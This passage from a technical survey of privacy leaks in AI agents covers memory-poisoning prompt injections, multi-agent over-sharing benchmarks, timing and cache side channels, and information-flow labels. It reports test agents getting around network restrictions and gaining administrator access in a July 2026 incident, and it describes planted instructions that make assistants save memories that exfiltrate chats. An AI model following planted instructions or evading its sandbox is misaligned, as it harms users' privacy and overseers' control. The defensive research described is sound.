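Vendors have mostly responded by giving agents fewer options to choose from. GitHub removed images from Copilot Chat, which left it nothing to choose among on that channel, and Anthropic took away links on fetched pages. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting. Willison reports that it limits outgoing network requests to help prevent the last stage of such a theft. Another approach is to set the agent's plan before it reads private data, although even CaMeL, an agent design that separates planning from data, leaves some channels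 of this kind open.

An operator can also hide the choice. If the agent on the health site opens both the treatment page and the prevention page every time and discards the one it doesn't need, the site's owner can't tell from the visits which one it needed. With two pages this adds only one request, but with 1,000 the agent has to make 1,000 requests for every page it uses. A provider that already keeps copies of public pages could give the agent a stored copy, and the site's owner would see no visit. A stored copy works for reading articles but not for buying something or checking a live price.

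Data that never reaches the agent cannot influence its choices. *SPILLage* reports that when irrelevant facts were removed from the background material before a run, agents also completed more of their tasks in most settings, with gains of up to 17.9 percentage points. The researchers identified the irrelevant facts by hand, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do before every purchase. The agent also still needs the relevant facts, and acting on them can reveal them. For example, it cannot buy glucose test strips without giving the shop reason to think that somebody has diabetes.

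## Leaks through memory, shared storage and messages between agents

In most of the leaks described so far, the same agent run read the private data and sent it out. The two steps can also happen days apart or in different agents. One session writes the data to something that outlasts it, such as a saved memory, a file or a message to another agent. A later session, possibly serving a different user, reads the data and passes it on. Lampson classed such places as storage channels.

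*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a study of tracking data through agents, includes a test case in which data leaks through an agent's memory. On day 1, the agent stores a confidential forecast that includes a revised revenue figure of $84.6 million. On day 4, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and uses it. Checking each session separately would miss the leak, because no data leaves the system in the first session and the agent appears only to be reading its own notes in the second.

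### Saved memories

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot save information across conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), this includes the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as "always answer formally". The model calls a memory tool to save a line of text, and the software adds the saved lines to the context of later conversations. An outsider who gets one instruction into memory can therefore influence every later conversation.

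Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that Rehberger demonstrated on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. The user opened an untrusted website or document, whose text made ChatGPT save a memory. The memory contained an instruction to put the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies into the address of an invisible image. The leak then continued in every new conversation, including those without untrusted content.

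Rehberger reported in May 2024 that websites could plant memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He demonstrated the full attack in June, and in September OpenAI stopped the Mac app from sending data out through images. Websites and documents could still write memories, so the attack would work again if an attacker found another way to send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats letting third-party text change memory as a flaw in itself, because memory is presumably a trusted record of the user's preferences.

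In 2025, Radware used a shared file to plant a memory in ChatGPT that made it leak data before answering each question. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Rehberger found the same pattern in Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft has since patched it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the personal version of Copilot. A link could make Copilot carry out an outsider's instructions as soon as the page loaded. Copilot would also fetch a web address that contained private text, as Rovo did. Finally, when a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save an instruction to its memory while still returning an ordinary-looking summary.

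Copilot's memories did not expire. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device are standard responses to a break-in, but none of them removed a planted memory. The user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it. In one of Varonis' examples, a planted memory made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Varonis says one could also make Copilot forward later replies to an outsider.

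Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Microsoft applied them on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis has seen no sign of real attacks, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because Varonis also says the memory write leaves nothing that security software would flag.

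### Stores that several users share

Each of those memories belonged to one user. Companies also give whole teams a shared store, often a retrieval index, which holds passages from many documents and returns the ones closest in meaning to a question. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a simple index selects passages by similarity, not by policy. A customer-support agent may therefore retrieve billing notes intended only for finance agents. The index holds a copy of the text, so the access rules on the original file do not protect the copy unless the builder applies them there too.

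Agents also add to shared stores themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps one member of a research group with crystallography experiments and saves the methods that worked in a shared "playbook". Another member later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished work. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and has no way to tell what is safe to share.

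The consequences are worse if the store contains credentials. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that keep several users' credentials in one memory. While serving Bob, an agent can retrieve a note it saved while serving Alice, and may then act in Alice's account. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem spread over two sessions. Testing whether Bob's task succeeded can miss the misuse, and 29 runs passed the official check while using another user's token. Misuse occurred mainly when memory held no credential of Bob's for the app and only one from another user, worded as if it belonged to the current user. It nearly disappeared when Bob's own credential was there too.

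### Messages between cooperating agents

Developers often divide a task among several agents, with a coordinator that delegates to workers. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data such agents pass to one another. Its 1,000 scenarios were divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three. A scheduling agent, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

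Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if any field outside the permitted set appeared in the channel under test. The researchers searched for planted markers and known formats, and used a language model to detect paraphrases, which made up 82 per cent of the leaks found. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94 of them.

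The two-agent runs gave these results:

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output, internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Shared memory leaked in 46.7 per cent of runs. The final output leaked less often than a single agent's output, which leaked in 43.2 per cent of runs, though El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain part of the difference. They also write that checks on the output alone miss 41.7 per cent of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9 per cent of runs, so an output check would have missed about 60 per cent of the runs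 that leaked.

The benchmark measures over-sharing rather than breaches, so a diagnosis sent to a worker agent counts as a leak even if no person ever sees it. The diagnosis may still stay in a log or reach an attacker later. The rates also depend on the set-up. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked data in 28 to 35 per cent of cases.

The models tested in AgentLeak date from 2024, but newer ones still pass data to the wrong people. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested 265 scenarios in which a team shares one system and each fact has a list of the people who may know it. With one agent per user, no lasting memory and a strong privacy instruction, Claude Fable 5.1 exposed 10.2 per cent of restricted facts to a user who was not allowed to know them in at least one of three runs, and GPT-6 Astra exposed 13.1 per cent.

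Gupta and colleagues also found that a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol almost never used personal facts unrelated to its task (0.2 per cent), but repeated 35.7 per cent of the private details attached to a fact it needed. For example, a scheduling agent needs to know that a colleague is unavailable at ten, but it may also reveal that the reason is a medical appointment.

Adding agents to a system spreads the same data further. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios without an attacker, using two to ten agents in different arrangements. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, but disclosure to agents that were present only because the system had grown rose from zero to 52.2 per cent as agents were added. The starting figure is necessarily zero because a two-agent system has no such agents.

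### Finding the channels with a matrix

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) warns that a system can pass separate tests of its database, its memory and its defences against planted instructions and still leak data along a path that crosses them. Designers may also overlook shared resources that nobody set up for communication. According to OpenAI, supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared internal service in the July 2026 incident in which its test agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

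Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to search for such paths, using a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. A cell contains R if the operation can reference the attribute and M if it can modify it. One file may need several rows, because one program may be able to read its contents while another can only find out whether it is locked.

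A storage channel requires an attribute that both the sender and the receiver can access. The sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. The two also need some way to start the exchange and keep it in sequence.

Suppose a company runs two agents that should not exchange data. The HR agent works on personnel files and has no outside connection. The support agent answers customers' emails. Both use the same memory, file store, package cache (a local copy of downloaded software) and activity log. A third agent summarises the log each week, and the support agent reads the summary to learn about outages.

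The columns below represent components instead of operations. This division is coarser, but it suits agents because anything an agent writes may depend on anything it has read.

| Shared attribute | HR agent | Support agent | Log summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: text of notes | R, M | R, M | – |
| File store: contents of personnel files | R, M | (R) | – |
| File store: names of files | R, M | R | – |
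| Package cache: which packages it holds | R, M | R, M | – |
| Log: text of entries | M | M, (R) | R |
| Weekly summary: text | – | R | M |

Data can flow from the HR agent to the support agent in any row with an M for the first and an R for the second. Three rows have this without the marks in brackets. The first is the shared memory. The second is the list of file names: the support agent cannot open a file called "Jones redundancy letter", but the name is enough. The third is the package cache, where the HR agent's choice among 1,000 packages could carry about ten bits. (How quickly a package arrives can also carry data, but that is a timing channel.)

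The marks in brackets come from a step that Kemmerer calls the transitive closure. If one component reads an attribute that a second component modifies, anything the second has read may indirectly reach the first. The support agent reads the weekly summary, which the summariser wrote after reading the log, so the support agent gets an R for the log, which contains the HR agent's tool calls. By the same reasoning, the shared memory gives the support agent an R for the contents of the personnel files, which the access rules forbid it to open.

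Kemmerer ignores channels between processes that belong to the same protection domain or are allowed to communicate directly. The analyst estimates the capacity of each remaining channel, then blocks it, adds noise to it or accepts it. Here the company could give each agent its own memory and cache and hide the file names. It could also keep the arguments of tool calls out of the log, but an investigator would have less evidence after a leak.

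Kemmerer notes that a matrix built from a written description cannot uncover every channel, so the analyst has to repeat the work on the code. The method also assumes that the sender and receiver collude, but agents can leak data without colluding. For example, the support agent can read a note in shared memory and repeat it to a customer.

### Separating users and tasks

The most direct remedy is to give each user, and where possible each task, a separate store. Software outside the agents has to enforce the separation, since an agent could skip its own checks. In a test in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), such software kept all memories private to the agent that wrote them, and no memory became available to another agent in 450 trials. The software controls who can see a memory but doesn't check whether it is true, so a malicious agent can still write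 falsehoods into any memory it shares.

Agents with less memory leak less, but they also gather fewer of the facts they need. In the PiSAs tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and one agent per user, adding both private and shared memory increased the share of necessary facts that the agents gathered by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on the privacy instruction. It also raised the exposure of restricted facts to the wrong users from 14.9–28.0 per cent to 35.6–50.0 per cent. Gupta and colleagues compared this combination with no memory at all, so these figures do not isolate the effect of shared memory.

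People disagree about which facts are harmless, which complicates the compromise of sharing only those. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) sets up a test in which the same category of information can be private for one user and not for another. The researchers plant such facts in ordinary-looking project files and check whether the facts reach another user's memory. The agent has to learn each user's wishes, because a fixed list of forbidden topics would be wrong for some users.

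Agents that work on the same task cannot be fully separated, but software can filter their messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked fields that were not permitted in messages and memory writes. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent and task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. The benchmark supplied the filter with the fields each task required, and a real deployment would need another way to determine them.

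Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, takes the recipient into account. Removing everything sensitive reduced leaks from 96.7 to 28.3 per cent but let through only 20.5 per cent of the disclosures the recipients were entitled to. RECONS reduced leaks to 29.25 per cent and let through 94.1 per cent of the permitted disclosures. Of its remaining leaks, 95.5 per cent happened because the detector failed to recognise the private data.

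### Rules for writing to memory

SpAIware and CoSnitch both depended on an untrusted page's ability to write a lasting memory. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes a defense in which the label on an existing entry can never change, so an entry from an untrusted source stays labeled as untrusted. Its text can become trusted only if the system shows it to the user and the user confirms it. The system then creates a new, trusted entry with exactly the text that the user saw.

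The rule takes up the user's attention, and people may come to approve memories as routinely as they approve tool calls. A planted memory can also look reasonable enough to approve. The rule protects only the integrity of memory, so a forecast that is true but confidential would still pass.

When several users share a store, the system also needs to record whose data each entry contains. *Whose Credential Is It?* found that much of the harm depended on whether the text in memory tied each credential to its owner. Much of the misuse returned when entries named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from the login system, not from the model's account of the conversation.

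Some planted entries will get through. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of AI-written software, recommends borrowing version history, expiry dates and rollback from databases. Expiry would have limited a CoSnitch memory to weeks or months, but it also deletes preferences the user wanted to keep. Rollback restores the memory but does not correct documents or messages that agents have already written using it.

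### Labels stored with the data

If the note had kept the forecast's "confidential" label, the report would have inherited it, and the system could have blocked any attempt to send the report outside the company. Separation and write rules would not have kept the forecast out of the report, because the same user's agent stored and retrieved it.

The label must outlast the session, but some agent designs track labels during a run and erase them at the end. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so a note based on an outside source keeps its label in every later session. The label also needs protection, since anyone who can write to the store could otherwise relabel an entry.

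*Flowsh* (2026) does the same for files. It is a shell, a program that runs an agent's commands. It stores each file's labels in the file system's record of the file, so the labels remain after a command ends and apply whichever path the agent uses to open the file. When a command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the file's old label with the labels of everything that may have influenced the command. Programs outside the sandbox can change these labels, so the method relies on the rest of the user's computer being trustworthy.

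Stored labels make label creep worse because the restrictions persist after a session ends. Suppose the HR agent reads a salary file and then saves a note that the company's financial year starts in April. The note gets the salary file's label, so the support agent cannot use it, although it contains nothing private. Removing the label whenever the model paraphrases something would avoid this, but a paraphrased salary would then lose its protection too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists finding rules that avoid both errors as an open research problem. Until such rules exist, an operator who wants to share the note needs someone with the authority to release it.

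## Leaks through timing and message size

A label can stop an agent from sending a note's text to the wrong person, but it doesn't control the size or timing of the agent's encrypted messages. Both can vary with private data, so they can reveal some of it to an outsider. How much they reveal depends on what the outsider can observe.

Observers can learn from the timing and size of messages without reading the private text. Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider, an employer or the operator of a café's wifi, sees the size, direction and time of every packet, and often the names of the sites contacted. Another customer of the same model service sees none of this traffic but can time the service's answers to their own requests. The operator of a website that an agent visits sees the agent's requests to that site and the time between them.

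### Streamed replies

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat services usually send tokens as the model produces them, so that the user can start reading at once. Web encryption hides a message's content but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. If each packet carries one token, an observer on the network path can work out the length of every token in order.

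Millions of sentences may fit the same sequence of token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed these down with a second language model, trained on the target assistant's writing style and given neighbouring sentences as context. They accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 per cent.

Several providers then began adding random filler to each message or sending several tokens together. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 attack as ineffective against these defences, but notes that later work could still reconstruct text in specialised fields such as medicine and law.

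The topic of a conversation is harder to hide than its words. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one chosen subject. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to each of 28 commercial models, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on wordings held back from training.

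The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect classifier and about 50 per cent for guessing. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 98 per cent, but its results table has only 12 models above that.) The scores were 82 to 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at once, and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's Nova models.

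In real traffic, few conversations are about money laundering, so even rare false alarms matter. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one, an observer of 17 of the models could find 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant ones with no false alarms. They advise caution about this projection. Caution is warranted because a classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 could easily make no mistakes on 11,716 questions, but in real traffic it would raise at least five false alarms for every relevant conversation it found.

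McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. The scores above predate these fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice.

Some services also generate text faster by predicting several tokens ahead and keeping the correct predictions, so predictable text arrives in larger groups. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75 per cent for all four prediction methods. When the model chose its words more randomly, accuracy for one method fell to 24 per cent, still well above the 2 per cent expected from random guessing.

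### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Change to the stream | Classifier score without it | Classifier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Filler of random length in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Five tokens sent together | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

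Padding disguises message sizes but leaves the timing unchanged. Batching tokens obscures both but makes the text appear in bursts. For most of the models tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. However, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99 per cent on them. Packet injection does not delay the text, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

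McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk, at least with current techniques. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would come closer to timing-sensitive noninterference, but would add considerable traffic and delay.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first token. To save work, many services store the intermediate results in a prompt cache. When a later prompt begins with the same text, they reuse those results up to the first token that differs. This works well for agents, because an agent resends its growing context to the model at every step.

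A model returns its first token sooner when the start of the prompt is cached. If customers share a cache, one customer can therefore infer from a fast response that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same start.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether 17 commercial providers cached prompts and shared those caches between customers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from another. If the second prompt consistently got a faster response than fresh random prompts, the two accounts shared a cache. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one model's cache among all customers. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, but kept the cache for GPT-4o mini within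 each customer organisation. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

Timing lets an attacker confirm a guessed prompt, but recovering an unknown one is much harder, because the attacker would have to find each token in turn and one mistake would prevent them from recovering the rest. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. They could not simply repeat a measurement, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. A form with a blank for a name is an easier target, since the attacker already knows the text before the blank.

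Laboratory attacks have been more successful. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three, with success rates of up to 100 per cent against unprotected installations of two widely used serving programs. Gu and colleagues point out that one of these attacks ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token. In *CacheSolidarity* (2026), Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, but disappears on a busy server, where waiting time dominates.

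An intermediary can bring back cache sharing after a provider has ended it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called them directly. But all three shared caches between customers who came through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials. The providers separated caches by organisation, and they treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

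At Groq, every cross-account test through the gateway hit the cache, compared with 4.8 per cent at OpenAI. Both providers state in the response how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker would not need to measure response times. Accounts no longer shared a cache when customers supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey received no further response.

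### The cost of separate caches

A separate cache for each user closes this leak between users. Gu and colleagues expected it to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users seldom send the same long opening. But Pennas and colleagues cite later evidence that up to 30 per cent of requests in real datasets share an opening with another user's request. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolating users' caches raised the median wait for the first token by roughly 45 per cent on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load.

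Researchers have therefore tried to restrict sharing only where it is risky. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, stops further reuse of an opening when several users reuse it suspiciously. It achieved up to 70 per cent more cache reuse and 30 per cent lower latency than full isolation. SafeKV, from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), isolates only entries that it classifies as sensitive, so a secret that the classifier misses has no protection. According to *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), SafeKV cut the extra wait for the first token from 50.41 to 11.74 per cent on a very large model.

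*Governing the KV Cache* proposes mixing a separate key for each customer into the cache's index at the point where prompts start to differ. Customers can then share cache entries for the common instructions but not for the private text that follows. The paper estimates that this keeps 93 per cent of the benefit of caching.

A service can also add random delays, or hold back every fast answer until it takes as long as a slow one. If it hides the difference completely, users lose the time savings, which can be 73 per cent of the wait, although the provider still saves computation. Yan and Zhang preserve more of the time savings by delaying answers only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive opening. Their system handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as isolation did. It does not delay the first few guesses, so it protects a long password better than a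 yes-or-no diagnosis.

### The traffic of agents at work

Some people run agents on their own computers to keep their questions private. The agent's web requests then go through the user's internet provider, which can usually see the name of each site but not the page. A research agent contacts dozens of sites, whereas a person researching a health problem may look at a few.

In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) counted 70 to 140 domains visited per query and tried to recover the user's question from them. They ran agents on known questions and recorded the sites each agent visited. They then gave GPT-4o five of these questions with their site lists, plus a new list, and asked it to reconstruct the question that produced the new list.

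GPT-4 scored the reconstructions of 20 test questions at 0.77 out of 1 for having the same purpose as the original, 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, and 0.52 for matching its specific subject. The paper's headline claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in prompts refers to these similarity scores, not to the share of questions recovered. Adding the time of each visit did not consistently improve the results, so most of the information came from the site names.

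Over seven sessions, Jeong and colleagues also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of invented users with high accuracy. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90, but such scores may partly reflect how common one answer is, since most people, for example, are not veterans.

The researchers tried hiding the real question among decoys. One decoy lowered the same-purpose score from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565, but each decoy requires another run of the agent. Visiting fewer sites protected the user about as well as one decoy, without the extra run. Limiting the visible sites to a tenth lowered the score to 0.61 and barely changed the rated quality of the agent's reports (8.54 against 8.55). On average, the defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29 per cent.

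A virtual private network (VPN) hides the names of the sites an agent visits from the internet provider, but packet sizes and timing remain visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, which recognises individual agents by these patterns and links their use to user attributes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives AgentPrint's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, as 0.866 out of 1.

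Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier using the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified the type of task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 66.5 to 78 per cent when the classifier used the traffic of a single agent. It was still 54 to 59 per cent without information about sizes, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so padding messages to disguise their size would not be enough to hide the task.

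The experiment favoured the observer because all the agents used the same small model and every task belonged to one of ten types the classifier had been trained on. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on teams with one communication structure and tested it on teams with another, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes a classifier that used the message traffic between agents to identify which of nine types of task they were doing. It was right 67 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. It reached that accuracy after only 40 per cent of the workflow, so an observer could learn what the agents were doing in time to act on it.

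### Leaks that planted instructions can steer

In the attacks on streamed replies and agent traffic described so far, the observer only records the patterns that the user's task happens to produce. Planted instructions can make an agent use the same patterns as a deliberate signal, because it can control the length of its answers and whether it searches the web before replying.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with skills, packages of instructions that users install to extend an agent. They modified skills to make the agent's behaviour depend on the user's question, such as whether it was medical. Someone watching the encrypted connection could then look for the resulting pattern. With two recognisable patterns per turn, an observer could distinguish up to 16 keywords over four turns. The skills sent nothing to an outside address, and automated security reviewers accepted them.

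The observer's decoder recognised 98.8 per cent of the marked traffic and mistook 8 per cent of ordinary traffic for marked traffic. These figures measure how well it detected the planted pattern. Li and colleagues leave to future work the question of how accurately whole facts about users can be recovered. The attacker needs the victim to install a skill and must be able to observe the victim's network traffic. The method fails if the victim runs several sessions at once through a VPN, because the observer cannot separate them.

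A website that planted the instructions does not need access to the network, because the agent sends its requests directly to the site. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the ways an agent could signal through permitted requests, including the interval between them, their length and whether it sends one at all. The design releases requests only in fixed time windows and pads structured outputs to fixed sizes. This slows the signal but does not stop it, since an agent limited to one standard request per minute could still signal a six-digit code in about 20 minutes by sending or withholding each request.

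Prompt caches are harder for an attacker to control, because the agent would have to send text with an agreed opening, and the developer's instructions normally come first in its prompt. But an agent that can call a model service from its own code could choose which of two agreed openings to send. A customer who shares the cache could then time requests with each opening to learn which one the agent sent, much as Mullen's program on Multics timed its reads of a public file.

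## Tracking labels through a language model

Padding and separate caches hide the size and timing of an agent's messages. A designer can use Denning's labels to control what the messages contain. An ordinary program's code shows which inputs each output uses, but a language model's code does not. The designer therefore has to decide how labels pass through the model and which component checks them.

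### Why the check sits outside the model

Developers can rely on the model's own judgement. They train models to ignore instructions planted in data, and many add a classifier that screens what the model reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such measures can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says modern models are good at resisting obvious injection attempts. Models can also take into account circumstances that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a colleague already knows a figure. If models keep improving, successful attacks may become too rare to justify labelling everything.

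The paper argues that a model should not be the only barrier. A model must interpret ambiguous instructions to decide what they authorise, and its decisions vary between runs and with small changes in the input. Attackers can also prepare separately against a model and the classifier guarding it, then defeat both together. The paper therefore treats the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request any action, and a reference monitor outside the model decides whether to allow it.

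*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with numbers. A monitor built on a model might refuse 99 per cent of forbidden requests, and an attacker would exploit the remaining 1 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks defeated one combination of trained defences every time and twelve other defences with similar ease. That study predates today's models, but the three attack chains that Cato published in December 2026 also got past Microsoft's defences against planted instructions.

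Resistance to attack would not prevent accidental leaks either, such as a sales figure sent to the wrong colleague.

Some critics object that a capable enough agent will break through any outside barrier. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents were running with some model-level safeguards disabled. They used a shared service for software packages to get around their network restrictions and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to gaps in the barrier, which restricted direct connections but let the package service send requests on the agents' behalf. The incident shows how hard it is to build a barrier without gaps. Still, engineers can inspect an explicit rule and narrow it without permitting anything it used to forbid, while retraining a model offers no such assurance.

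### Labelling, joining and checking

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, an agent whose surrounding software enforces labels. Each label has an integrity part, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality part, which is either "public" or "private", or a set of permitted readers. The software handles each tool call in four steps.

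1. A wrapper around the tool labels what the tool returns. It can label the whole result or separate fields, so an email's sender can count as trusted while its body does not.
2. The software adds the result to the model's context and joins its label into the context label, which therefore covers everything the model has read.
3. When the model requests another tool call, the request and every argument the model wrote get the context label.
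4. Before running the call, the software compares these labels with the tool's policy. The call runs only if the policy allows all of them.

Anything joined with untrusted data becomes untrusted. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. Under the first, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action", a tool runs only if nothing untrusted has influenced the request. Under the second, "permitted flow", a tool may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Planted instructions can still steer the agent under permitted flow, but the policy limits what they can make it do.

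In its work with GitHub, Microsoft labels content from public repositories public and untrusted, and content from private ones private and trusted. With these labels, the leak from Alex's private repository stops at the last step:

| Step | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to deal with open issues | trusted, public | trusted, public | – |
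| The agent reads Sofia's issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | Allow |
| The agent reads a private file | trusted, private | untrusted, private | Allow |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | untrusted, private | untrusted, private | Block |

Microsoft's policy forbids posting to a public channel from a context that is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, never has a context that is both, so it can finish without asking anyone.

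Microsoft also gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but has no right to see them yet. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} for the first email and {Alex, Marco} for the second. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

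{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the software will not send a reply to Marco unless Alex approves it. If Priya had copied Marco in, her email's readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out at once.

### Label creep

The software would also hold back a reply that told Marco only that Alex would answer next week. It cannot determine which emails the model used, so it must assume that every word depends on everything in the context. As the agent reads more emails, the set of permitted readers can only shrink. After a dozen emails with different recipients, the set may contain only Alex, and the agent then needs approval to write to anyone else.

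Every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything", so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Sabelfeld and Myers described the same problem in ordinary programs as label creep.

Researchers can use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, to measure how much context labels and policy checks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. It gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 attack goals, which it plants as instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran a basic agent on GPT-4o without attacks. Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed 84 per cent of the tasks with no policy checks and 42 per cent with context labels and checks.

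### Keeping text out of the planner's context

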